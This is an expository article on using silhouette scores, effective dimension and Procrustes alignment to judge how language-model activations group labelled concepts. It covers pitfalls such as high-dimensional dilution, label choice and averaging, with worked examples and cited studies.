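# Silhouette Scores, Effective Dimension and Procrustes Alignment as Measures of How Neural Networks Group Concepts

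## Activations, concepts and domains

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one list per token, called an activation vector. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 4,096 numbers specifies a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so running a set of inputs through a network produces a set of points.

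Researchers who study the internals of trained networks often ask whether the points for related concepts, such as animals or emotions, lie close together. A domain is a group of concepts that the researcher labels in advance. Three measures are common in this work. The silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Effective dimension counts the directions in which a set of points varies substantially. Procrustes alignment is the rotation or reflection that best fits one set of points onto another. The results of all three depend on which points the researcher chooses.

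### From a network to a set of points

A researcher might pick 30 concepts, six from each of five domains, and look at one layer of a model, where each token has 4,096 numbers.

| Domain | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Animals | dog, horse, eagle, salmon, bee, snake |
| Emotions | joy, grief, anger, fear, pride, shame |
| Tools | hammer, saw, drill, wrench, chisel, file |
| Legal terms | contract, verdict, statute, appeal, plaintiff, bail |
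| Foods | bread, cheese, rice, soup, apple, honey |

A width of 4,096 is common. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports it for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports it for a 7-billion-parameter model. Both models have 32 layers. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the same width for several other open models of about that size, though the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 has a width of 3,584.

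Measuring how a network groups concepts requires labelling them first, and the choice of labels affects the result. Salmon, for example, could be labelled an animal or a food. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) let an animal carry several labels, so an alligator counts both as a reptile or amphibian and as a water animal. The standard silhouette coefficient doesn't allow this because it requires every point to be in exactly one group. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2025) merged 30 subjects from a multiple-choice exam for language models into four domains: mathematics, biomedicine, law and humanities. Merging them differently would have produced different groups from the same points. *LASA* (2026), which deals with model safety across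 languages, makes this dependence on labels explicit by scoring one set of activations twice, once grouped by language and once by meaning.

Researchers can also start without labels. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) sorted the activation vectors of words into 1,000 clusters per layer, then looked for a human category that fitted each cluster, requiring a 90% match. Across seven older models, 43.6% to 72.4% of clusters had a fitting category. A researcher who fixes the domains beforehand cannot find the remaining clusters.

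Next come the prompts. A bare word is often a poor one: "file" and "drill" each have a sense that has nothing to do with tools, and the model needs surrounding text to settle which is meant. The fullest recipe comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotion words in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It goes as follows:

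1. The model writes short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, 12 stories on each of 100 topics, so 1,200 per emotion.
2. The researchers record the activations at each layer while the model processes each story, and average them over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They average again over the 1,200 stories, which leaves one vector per emotion.
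4. They subtract the mean over all the emotions.
5. They remove the directions in which activations on emotionally neutral text vary most, enough of them to cover half of that text's variance.

The result is a concept vector, a single point that represents a concept. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without the final clean-up step. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers have 4,096 numbers, as in the example.

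Other researchers choose differently at nearly every step. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues used the activations of the last token of each question instead of an average. In most language models, a token's activations can depend on the text before it but not on the text after it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole question. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) also uses the last token. In one version the input is the concept alone, and in another it is a request to summarize the concept in one word.

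Hipolito Garcia and colleagues recorded every layer, Leckie and colleagues recorded every second layer, and Sofroniew and colleagues drew most of their results from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The choice of layer matters because early layers mostly reflect the current word and later ones its context. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose in a message about a painkiller from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the strength of the "terrified" vector did not clearly change in the early layers but changed a lot in the late ones.

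Suppose the researcher in the example writes 20 prompts per concept and takes one activation vector from each. That gives 600 activation vectors, or 30 concept vectors after averaging. If the prompts vary independently, averaging 20 of them shrinks the prompt-to-prompt scatter by a factor of √20, about 4.5. The silhouette scores for the 30 concept vectors and the 600 activation vectors are therefore different quantities, and a paper should state which one it reports.

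### Distance, spread and chance

Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching coordinates. For example, (1, 0) and (4, 4) are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two points from the origin, regardless of how far away they are. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine is x·y / (|x| |y|), the sum of the products of matching coordinates divided by the product of the two lengths. The points (1, 1) and (3, 3) are at cosine distance 0, though their Euclidean distance is about 2.8. Points at right angles are at cosine distance 1, and points in opposite directions are at cosine distance 2.

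Cosine distance depends on where the origin is, so it can change if the researcher first mean-centres the points by subtracting their average from each. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) lie in almost the same direction from the origin, at cosine distance 0.02. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), at cosine distance 2, the largest possible value. The Euclidean distance is 2 before and after. Centred vectors also add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosine similarity. Sofroniew and colleagues found negative cosine similarity between joy and sadness, as one would expect, but their vectors were centred, so some pairs had to have negative similarity.

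Covariance describes the shape of the cloud of points. To calculate it for two coordinates, we multiply each point's deviations from the two averages, add up the products and divide by the number of points minus one. A positive covariance means the cloud slopes upward to the right. The covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates, with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal.

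Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to that, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) derive in *Principal component analysis* that these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, that each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along its eigenvector, and that the eigenvalues add up to the total variance. For example, for the four points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each coordinate has variance 20/3 and the covariance is 16/3. The first component runs along the rising diagonal and has eigenvalue 12. The second is perpendicular to it and has eigenvalue 4/3, so the first component holds 90% of the variance.

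Although each of the 30 concepts has 4,096 coordinates, the centred points have at most 29 non-zero eigenvalues, because they sum to zero and any one of them can be calculated from the other 29. The six animals, centred on their own average, have at most five. Jolliffe and Cadima add that when there are far fewer points than coordinates, the principal components of a sample can differ greatly from those of the population it came from.

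A linear probe is a classifier fitted to predict a label from activation vectors. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label based on the sum. With two domains in two dimensions, its boundary is a straight line with one domain on each side. Often no such line exists for 30 points in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions a linear probe can always separate them, barring exact coincidences, for any labels, even random ones. Accuracy on the points used to fit the probe is therefore uninformative here, and the researcher has to test it on other points. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a further check by Hewitt and Liang, in which the researcher fits a second probe to randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe.

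Even a held-out test can overstate how well a probe detects a concept if the test prompts resemble the training prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to tell 15 emotions apart in written dialogues. On held-out dialogues in which the speaker expressed the emotion naturally, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that scored highest had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspected that the probe was detecting quirks of the dialogues.

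The permutation baseline also uses random labels. The researcher keeps the points fixed, shuffles their labels and recomputes the score. Repeating this a thousand times shows what scores chance produces for these points, and the real score is meaningful if few of the shuffled scores reach it. There are about 11 quadrillion ways to split 30 concepts into five groups of six, so the researcher tests only a random sample. For Procrustes alignment, the researcher shuffles the pairing between the two sets of points instead of the labels.

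The shuffle of the 600 activation vectors should keep each concept's 20 prompts together. Prompts about bees produce similar activations whether or not those activations lie near the ones for horses, so shuffling prompts individually underestimates how much grouping to expect by chance.

A related baseline replaces the real points with random ones. *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona* (2026), which studies word vectors for a small constructed language, uses an algorithm to form the groups and picks the settings with the best silhouette score. Because that procedure would find some structure even in noise, the paper compares its result with 30 runs of the same algorithm on random points.

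### Three meanings of "grouped by domain"

A claim that a model groups concepts by domain can be about compactness, decodability or use. Compactness means that members of a domain are closer to one another than to members of other domains. Decodability means that a classifier can predict the domain from the activation vector. Use means that the model's later computation depends on the domain information, so changing that information would change the output.

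Groups can be decodable without being compact. For example, if red and blue dots form two long parallel stripes with a small gap between them, a straight line separates the colours perfectly, but most red dots are nearer to some blue dots than to the far end of their own stripe.

The silhouette coefficient measures compactness. If every point has a positive silhouette, the groups are also decodable, because the simple rule of assigning each point to the group with the smallest average distance gets every point right. A low silhouette is no evidence against decodability, as the stripes show. Effective dimension does not compare domains. Applied to the six animals, it describes whether they spread out in one direction or several, which is relevant to the shape of a clump but does not establish that there is one. Procrustes alignment measures whether the arrangement of points in one set recurs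 in another. It will detect the similarity if two models both put the animals in a clump, but it can find an equally good match between two models that both scatter the 30 concepts without regard to domain.

None of the three measures is evidence that the network uses the grouping it describes. Each uses only recorded activations, so a researcher could delete every later layer after the recording and get the same scores. Probes have the same limitation. Belinkov objects that researchers train a probe separately from the model, so its success doesn't show whether the model relies on the information the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions, for example, that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

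Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes and then transplanted activations from one picture's run into another's. In the final layers, a linear probe could recover the count from the patches containing a shape more than 90% of the time, but transplanting those patches' activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the transplant changed the answer from 1 to 2.

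Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They took an existing probe for truthfulness, split the model's activations into many components and removed some of them. Removing components that weighed heavily in both the probe and the model's true-or-false answer changed that answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Removing an equal number that weighed heavily only in the probe changed it on 6%, and removing random ones changed it on 1%.

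A network can also use a property that does not form visible clumps in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, however, the easy property accounted for over half of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, and a PCA plot showed clumps only for the easy property. Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that such analyses are useless, since the property that stood out did play a causal role. But they would call a pattern of activity a representation only if the information can be reliably decoded from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way.

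Leckie and colleagues ran an intervention of this kind at the level of domains. They had open models list animals and found that activation for words such as "water" rises just before a model switches to animals in that category. They then added vectors derived from these activations while a model was writing its list, which made it more likely to switch to a chosen category.

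## The silhouette coefficient

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced the coefficient as a check on clustering algorithms, which sort points into groups without using labels. The calculation needs only the distances between the points and the group each point belongs to. For a point i, it goes as follows:

1. Average the distances from i to the other members of its own group. This is a(i).
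2. For each of the other groups, average the distances from i to all of its members. The smallest of these averages is b(i).
3. Calculate s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

If a point is the only member of its group, a(i) is undefined, so Rousseeuw sets s(i) to 0, which he admits is arbitrary. The score for a whole set of points is the average of s(i).

When a is smaller than b, the formula reduces to 1 − a/b, so a silhouette of 0.5 means that a point's own group is on average half as far away as the nearest other group. When a is larger, the formula reduces to b/a − 1, so a silhouette of −0.5 means that the nearest other group is on average half as far away as the point's own group. At 0, the two groups are equally far away.

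### A worked example

Suppose three animals and three tools each have a single coordinate, so the distance between two concepts is the difference between their coordinates.

| Concept | Coordinate | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0.63 |
| horse | 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 0.64 |
| eagle | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | −0.33 |
| hammer | 7 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| saw | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0.83 |
| drill | 9 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.79 |

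The dog is at distance 1 from the horse and 5 from the eagle, so a = 3. Its distances from the tools are 7, 8 and 9, so b = 8 and s = 5/8. The eagle's average distance is 4.5 from the other animals but only 3 from the tools, so its silhouette is negative. The average silhouette over all six concepts is 0.54, which doesn't show that one of the animals has a negative value.

With two domains, there is only one candidate for b. Adding three foods at −2, −3 and −4, which are on average 3 away from the dog, lowers the dog's b from 8 to 3 and its silhouette to 0. The horse's silhouette falls to 0.38, and the average for the original six concepts drops from 0.54 to 0.39, though none of them has moved. Since b is a minimum, adding a domain can lower an existing point's silhouette or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Scores from a study with two domains and a study with ten are therefore not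 comparable.

### Found clusters and given labels

A clustering algorithm such as k-means splits points into however many groups (k) the researcher chooses, even if the points have no natural groups. Rousseeuw wanted to know whether the groups were real and which k was best. If k is too low, the algorithm merges natural groups, which raises a. If k is too high, it splits a natural group into neighbouring pieces, which lowers b. Either error reduces the silhouette, so he suggested trying several values of k on the same points and keeping the one with the highest average silhouette.

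In one of his examples, political science students in Belgium rated how different twelve countries were from one another. The average silhouette was 0.28 for two groups and 0.33 for three, and no larger number of groups scored higher. In *Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width*, Batool and Hennig (2019) tested algorithms that search directly for the grouping with the highest average silhouette. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025), a study of network clustering, reports that the silhouette underestimates the number of groups when they are weakly or moderately separated.

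Rousseeuw kept the distances fixed and varied the grouping, whereas researchers who compare activations across layers or models keep the grouping fixed while the distances vary. In the worked example, a clustering algorithm could put the eagle with the tools, which would raise the average from 0.54 to 0.71. A researcher testing whether the model groups animals together can't move the eagle, because it is an animal whatever its activations are.

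Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2021), in *Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers*, adapted the silhouette to classes known in advance by replacing the distances with the probabilities that a classifier assigns to each class. They note that researchers can no longer use the average silhouette to choose the number of groups, but can still use it to compare classifiers on the same dataset. Comparing layers is similar in that the concepts and labels stay the same. But distances in two layers can differ for many reasons, including the amount of prompt-to-prompt scatter, so a higher score in a later layer doesn't by itself mean that the model has moved the domains farther apart.

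Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, provide a well-controlled example of scoring fixed labels. They adjusted vectors for words and sentences over 1,000 steps so that a linear classifier could predict a label, such as whether a film review was positive. The silhouette score for those labels rose during training. The items, labels and number of coordinates stayed constant, so the rise reflects a change in how the vectors were grouped.

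Two clustering methods can swap ranks when the silhouette is computed from given labels instead of the clusters each method found. *Breaking the Reclustering Barrier in Centroid-based Deep Clustering* (2024) tested a new clustering method against a baseline on images of traffic signs. The new method recovered the true classes much more accurately, and it had the higher silhouette when the researchers used the true labels. The baseline scored higher when they used the clusters each method had found. A paper that reports a silhouette for activations should therefore specify whether the groups came from the researcher or from an algorithm.

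Biologists use the score in a similar way when they combine measurements of single cells from several laboratories. They want to check whether they have removed the differences between laboratories while keeping the differences between cell types. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found that silhouette-based scores cannot reliably assess either, because such data typically violate the measure's assumptions.

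### The 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7 thresholds

On a common scale, an average silhouette above 0.7 indicates strong structure, above 0.5 reasonable structure, above 0.25 weak structure, and anything lower no substantial structure. The usual source for these cutoffs is *Finding Groups in Data* (1990), a textbook Rousseeuw wrote with Leonard Kaufman; they are not in his 1987 paper. Later papers use different values for the lowest cutoff. *Evaluating performance of health care facilities at meeting HIV-indicator reporting requirements*, a study of clinics in Kenya, cites the book for a cutoff of 0.2. *Classifying development stages of primeval European beech forests* uses 0.25, and most of its clusterings score below that.

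The scale is a rule of thumb for the output of clustering algorithms, which look for groups of nearby points. Labels that a researcher chose without looking at the activations usually score lower than the best possible grouping of the same points, and never higher.

The highest possible score also depends on the set of points. Sträng and Dinh (2025), in *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering*, derived an upper bound on the score of any grouping of a given set of points. For each point, they sort the distances to all the others and try every possible group size. At each size, the point scores highest when its group consists of its nearest neighbours and all the other points form the other group. The highest score over all sizes is the point's upper bound, and the average of the points' bounds is the upper bound for the dataset.

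In the worked example, the eagle is at distances 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 from the other concepts. Its best case is a group of two with the hammer, which gives a = 2 and b = 4, so its silhouette can't exceed 0.5 under any grouping. The upper limit for all six concepts is 0.77.

Sträng and Dinh also ran an algorithm that looks for the grouping with the highest average silhouette, and compared its groupings with the known classes. They used the adjusted Rand index to measure agreement, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

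| Dataset | Classes | Agreement with true classes | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic samples | 2 | 1.000 | 0.358 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 0.803 | 0.180 |
| Wholesale customers | 2 | 0.394 | 0.400 |

The algorithm recovered the two classes of ceramics perfectly, yet the silhouette for that result is weak on the textbook scale. The digits scored in the range for no substantial structure, though their clusters matched the true classes well. The customer data had the highest silhouette of the three and the worst match to the true classes. The ceramics could not have scored much higher, since the ceiling was 0.403 for any grouping with at least 44 samples per group, the size of the smaller group the algorithm found. In an artificial dataset with five clusters in 64 dimensions, the ceiling was 0.376, so no grouping could have been "reasonable" on the textbook scale. The best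 achievable score can be well below the ceiling.

These results are strong evidence against applying fixed silhouette thresholds to activations. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and their groups may have any shape, both of which can lower the score. A score of 0.2 could be close to the highest that a layer allows. Reporting the score with the ceiling for the same points and the scores from shuffled labels is more informative.

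### Averaging over points or over domains

Rousseeuw averaged the silhouette values over all points, so a domain with more points has more influence. Averaging within each domain first, and then across domains, gives every domain the same weight.

In the worked example, the animals average 0.31 and the tools 0.77. The average over points and the average over domains are both 0.54, because the domains are the same size. If there were 30 tools and three animals, and each domain kept its average, the average over points would be 0.73. With 30 animals and three tools, it would be 0.35. The average over domains would be 0.54 in both cases.

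*Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas, 2024) shows the same effect with four artificial clusters of 100 points each, two of which overlap. The average over points and the average over clusters were both 0.623. Adding 5,000 points to a cluster far from the others raised the average over points by 41%, to about 0.88, but left the average over clusters about the same. The overlap remained but now involved only a small share of the points. Adding the points instead to a cluster close to its neighbours lowered the average over points.

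The Python library scikit-learn averages over points, while the R package clusterCrit averages over clusters, so two researchers can get different scores from the same data without realizing why. Semoglou, Likas and Pavlopoulos (2026) argue in *Composite Silhouette* that neither method is always right, since averaging over clusters can give too much weight to noise in a small cluster. For labelled domains, though, averaging over domains seems the better default, because the number of tools or emotions in the sample usually depends on how many the researcher thought of, and that shouldn't affect the result. Listing each domain's score is better still.

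The exact silhouette score requires the distance between every pair of points (Sarpe, Pietracaprina and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable and Distributed Silhouette Approximation*). That is about 180,000 distances for 600 activation vectors, which is trivial to compute, but about 500 billion for a million vectors, so researchers often work with a random sample. A sample drawn uniformly at random from all points may contain few or no members of a small domain. Pavlopoulos and colleagues recommend drawing the same number of points from each group when averaging over groups.

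### What leaves the score unchanged

Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the silhouette unchanged, because a and b grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to all distances changes it. For the dog, which has a = 3 and b = 8, adding 2 to each lowers the silhouette from 0.63 to 0.50. Squaring the original distances instead raises it to 0.80. This matters in practice because the data-processing system Apache Spark has a fast version of the score that uses squared Euclidean distance, as Sarpe and colleagues note.

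The effect of a change to the activations themselves depends on the distance:

| Change to all activation vectors | Euclidean silhouette | Cosine silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect them | unchanged | unchanged |
| Multiply them by one positive number | unchanged | unchanged |
| Add the same vector to each | unchanged | can change |
| Stretch some directions more than others | can change | can change |

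Rotation preserves lengths and angles. Uniform scaling preserves angles and multiplies every Euclidean distance by the same factor, so a tenfold difference in scale between two models' activations does not by itself affect either score.

Shifting the points, as mean-centring does, can change the cosine silhouette but not the Euclidean one. Suppose two animals are at (2, 1) and (4, 2), and two tools are at (1, 2) and (2, 4). The animals lie in the same direction from the origin, as do the tools, so the average cosine silhouette is 1. Subtracting the overall mean, (2.25, 2.25), lowers it to 0.26. The Euclidean silhouette is 0.11 both before and after. The same four points therefore look perfectly, loosely or barely grouped depending on the distance measure and the centring, so a reader needs to know both to interpret the score.

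Rescaling each coordinate to have the same variance stretches the space, giving low-variance coordinates as much influence as high-variance ones. Removing directions is an extreme case because it shrinks them to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with the directions that varied most on neutral text.

### Other cluster indices

Several other indices compare the spread within groups to the separation between them. Semoglou and colleagues describe two of the best known. Both are easy to calculate for the six concepts in the worked example, where the animals are centred at 2 and the tools at 8.

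The Davies-Bouldin index measures each group's scatter as the average distance of its members from its centre. For every pair of groups, it divides the sum of their scatters by the distance between their centres. It then averages the largest ratio for each group. A lower index is better because it means the groups are compact relative to the distance between them. The animals have a scatter of 2 and the tools 0.67, and their centres are 6 apart, so the index is 2.67/6 = 0.44.

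The Calinski-Harabasz index divides the variation between group centres by the variation within groups, after adjusting for the number of points n and groups k. The between-group sum of squares is 54 and the within-group sum is 16, which gives (54/(k − 1)) / (16/(n − k)) = 13.5. Higher values are better, but the index has no upper limit and grows with the sample. Duplicating every point raises it to 33.75 without changing the arrangement, so it's poor for comparing studies of different sizes.

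Both indices represent a group by its centre, and neither scores individual points, so neither would single out the eagle. Mickus and colleagues chose the silhouette partly because it doesn't need centres. But all three measures work best for compact, roughly round groups.

Density-based indices are designed for clusters of other shapes. Density-Based Clustering Validation (DBCV), which also runs from −1 to 1, counts two points as close if a chain of neighbours connects them without a large gap. The two long parallel stripes from the previous section would score well on this index if the gap between them were wider than the gaps within each stripe. However, DBCV has to estimate how densely the points lie, and six concepts per domain are too few for a good estimate, so it is better suited to the 600 activation vectors than to the 30 concept vectors.

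## Why separate domains can score near zero and confounded ones can score high

In thousands of dimensions, two domains can have a silhouette score of 0.006 even though a linear boundary separates them almost perfectly. A score near zero therefore does not show that a model fails to separate them. Domains can also score high only because the researcher worded their prompts differently.

### The dilution effect

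Suppose two domains form round clouds of points in d dimensions. In each coordinate, the points follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around the centre of their domain, and the two centres are a distance Δ apart. The silhouette follows in three steps:

1. Two points from the same domain differ in each coordinate by an amount with variance 2σ². Over d coordinates their average squared distance is 2dσ², so a ≈ √(2dσ²).
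2. Two points from different domains have the same scatter plus the gap between the centres. Their average squared distance is 2dσ² + Δ², so b ≈ √(2dσ² + Δ²).
3. Since a is smaller than b, s = 1 − a/b, which gives s ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + Δ²/(2dσ²)).

With σ = 1, d = 4,096 and Δ = 10, a is about 90.5, b is about 91.1 and the silhouette is about 0.006. The best linear boundary runs halfway between the centres, five standard deviations from each, so only about one point in 3.5 million falls on the wrong side. The boundary uses only the direction that joins the two centres, while the distances in the silhouette also include scatter in the other 4,095 directions, which carries no information about the domain and makes the difference between the domains relatively small.

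| Dimensions (σ = 1, Δ = 10) | Silhouette |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 | 0.006 |

The boundary is equally accurate in every row. In 4,096 dimensions, the centres would have to be about 80 standard deviations apart for the silhouette score to reach 0.25, the textbook threshold for weak structure, and about 157 apart for it to reach 0.5.

A score of 0.006 can be far above chance. With 300 activation vectors in each domain, shuffled labels would give scores so close to zero that practically none would reach 0.006. Comparing the score with this permutation baseline therefore reveals a separation that a reader using the textbook scale would dismiss.

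Averaging over prompts also changes the score, even though the model stays the same. Suppose all the scatter within a domain comes from the prompts, so that its concepts would coincide if each were averaged over infinitely many prompts. Averaging n independent prompts then divides σ² by n. The silhouette would rise from 0.006 to 0.10 with 20 prompts per concept, to 0.21 with 50, and to 0.75 with 1,200, the number of stories Sofroniew and colleagues used for each emotion.

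Averaging helps much less if concepts in the same domain differ from one another. If those differences account for half of the variance, averaging 50 prompts raises the score only to about 0.012. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a higher score for concept vectors than for single activations unless they know how many prompts went into each average.

Dilution is related to distance concentration, a general property of high-dimensional data. *CFOF* (2019), a paper on detecting anomalies, describes it as the tendency of distances to become almost indistinguishable as the number of dimensions grows, so that their standard deviation shrinks relative to their average. In the example, distances within a domain average 90.5, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Distances between domains are about 0.55 larger on average.

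The silhouette can still be useful in high dimensions for choosing the number of clusters, as Powell (2022) found in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*. Powell tested 24 indices, including the silhouette, on simulated clusters in 5 to 350 dimensions, and measured how clearly each index's scores favored the true number of clusters over one more or one fewer. For well-separated normal clusters, all but one index did as well or better as the number of dimensions increased.

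The two results are compatible. In Powell's analysis, the squared distance between cluster centres, Δ², grows with the number of dimensions, d, because new coordinates add separation as well as noise. If Δ² grows in proportion to d, the ratio in the formula stays constant and so does the silhouette. Dilution occurs when only a few directions carry domain information but every direction carries noise.

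There is some evidence that language models are in that situation. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models play 30 personas in 15-turn conversations, then tried to identify the persona from the activations. They compared a linear probe with a method that uses the ten nearest neighbours by cosine distance. They also ran the neighbour method after reducing the activations to ten dimensions, using either PCA or the probe's ten most important directions, and fitted both reductions on training conversations only. They measured AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random example of a persona above a random example of another persona, so 0.5 is chance.

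| Model | Linear probe | Neighbours, all dimensions | Neighbours, 10 PCA directions | Neighbours, 10 probe directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The probe did much better than the neighbour method, but most of the gap closed when the neighbour method used only directions relevant to the persona, as dilution would predict. Euclidean and cosine distance gave similar results, so the choice of distance did not explain the gap. The pattern did not hold for single sentences labelled by sentiment, where using the probe's directions changed the neighbour method's AUC by only −0.06 to +0.01. The size of the dilution therefore seems to depend on the task, so researchers need to measure it.

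### Shape, size and large coordinates

The formula assumes round domains of similar spread. If the domains are instead two thin parallel stripes like those described earlier, each 30 units long and 3 units apart, most of the distance between two points comes from their positions along the stripes, whether or not they are on the same stripe. The average distance is 10 within a stripe and 10.8 between stripes, so the silhouette is only about 0.07, even though a straight line separates the stripes perfectly.

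Curved domains have the same problem. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* gives nested rings and interlocking half-moons as examples. Cutting each moon into shorter arcs raises the score, so an analyst who trusted the silhouette would split a real group. Points on an outer ring can have negative silhouettes, because they are on average closer to a small inner ring than to each other. If a model arranged the months in a circle around some other domain, the months would score badly for this reason.

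Unequal group sizes also cause errors when the silhouette is used to choose the number of groups. The same study simulated networks of 240 or 600 nodes with three or eight communities, running each setting 200 times. When half of the possible links within communities existed but only a tenth of those between them, the silhouette always gave the right number for communities of equal size. It was never right when one community held most of the nodes, because merging the small communities raised the average score. Getting the number right also didn't ensure that the groups matched the true communities. In one setting with unequal communities, the silhouette correctly gave three in 71% of runs, but the median adjusted Rand index, a measure of that match, was 0.29.

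Imbalance also matters when the researcher fixes the labels in advance, since a small domain next to a large one can score poorly.

A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate the distances. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A large coordinate has no effect on Euclidean distance if its value is the same for every input. But suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 300 and the model's other 1,535 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. The first coordinate then accounts for 98% of the average squared distance, so the silhouette mostly measures whether that coordinate differs between domains. Two domains whose centres are 10 apart in the remaining coordinates would score less than 0.001, compared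 with about 0.016 without the large coordinate.

Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance removes this dominance but can amplify noise, so it is worth reporting the score both ways, along with the share of the total variance that the largest coordinates hold. (Such coordinates also lower the effective dimension.)

### The single-cell case

The biologists mentioned earlier, who combine single-cell data from several laboratories, have run into these problems with real data. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, and they call the cells from one laboratory or donor a batch. Rautenstrauch and Ohler examined two silhouette-based scores that researchers use to judge how well they have corrected for differences between batches:

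- The cell-type score uses cell types as the groups and converts the average silhouette to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula (s + 1)/2. Higher is better, and 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary silhouette of 0.
- The batch score uses batches as the groups and averages 1 − |s|, usually within each cell type. A silhouette of 0 is supposed to mean that the batches overlap, so a score of 1 is supposed to mean perfect mixing.

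The cell-type score corresponds to a silhouette score for labelled concept domains, and the batch score corresponds to a check that prompts in different templates or languages have similar activations. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found silhouette-based batch scores in 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals alone.

In simulations with two-dimensional points, three arrangements that all kept the cell types apart, and were equally good biologically, had cell-type scores from 0.77 to 0.93 depending on how far apart and how round the clusters were. Three other arrangements all scored 0.65, equivalent to an ordinary silhouette of 0.30, but for different reasons. Strong batch effects had distorted the clusters in one, the cell types were similar in another, and the third was an artificial edge case. The same score can therefore result from a serious technical fault or from a harmless similarity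 between cell types.

The batch score has another flaw, which Rautenstrauch and Ohler call the nearest-cluster issue. Suppose batches 1 and 2 overlap, and so do batches 3 and 4, but the two pairs are far apart. Because b measures distance only to the nearest other group, every cell has a silhouette near 0 and the batch score is close to 1. In their simulation, the score was 0.98 both when all four batches overlapped completely and when the two pairs were far apart. A researcher checking whether a concept has the same activations in four languages could likewise get a high score even though the languages form two distant pairs.

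They then compared versions of three real datasets, knowing the quality of each version. Each dataset had one uncorrected version, at least one with weak correction, and at least one with effective correction. The bone marrow set had 24,704 cells from four samples and two sites, the lung atlas had 584,944 cells from 107 donors, and the breast atlas had 51,367 cells from 82 donors.

| Dataset | Batch score | Cell-type score |
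|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow | Wrong order; favoured some worse versions | Almost the same for no correction and weak correction |
| Lung atlas | Right order, but small differences | About the same for weak and effective correction |
| Breast atlas | Reverse order; the worst version scored best | Right order |

The cell-type score worked on the breast atlas, which has well-separated cell types and only small batch effects. But it did not reliably pick out the better version in the harder datasets, where researchers need it most.

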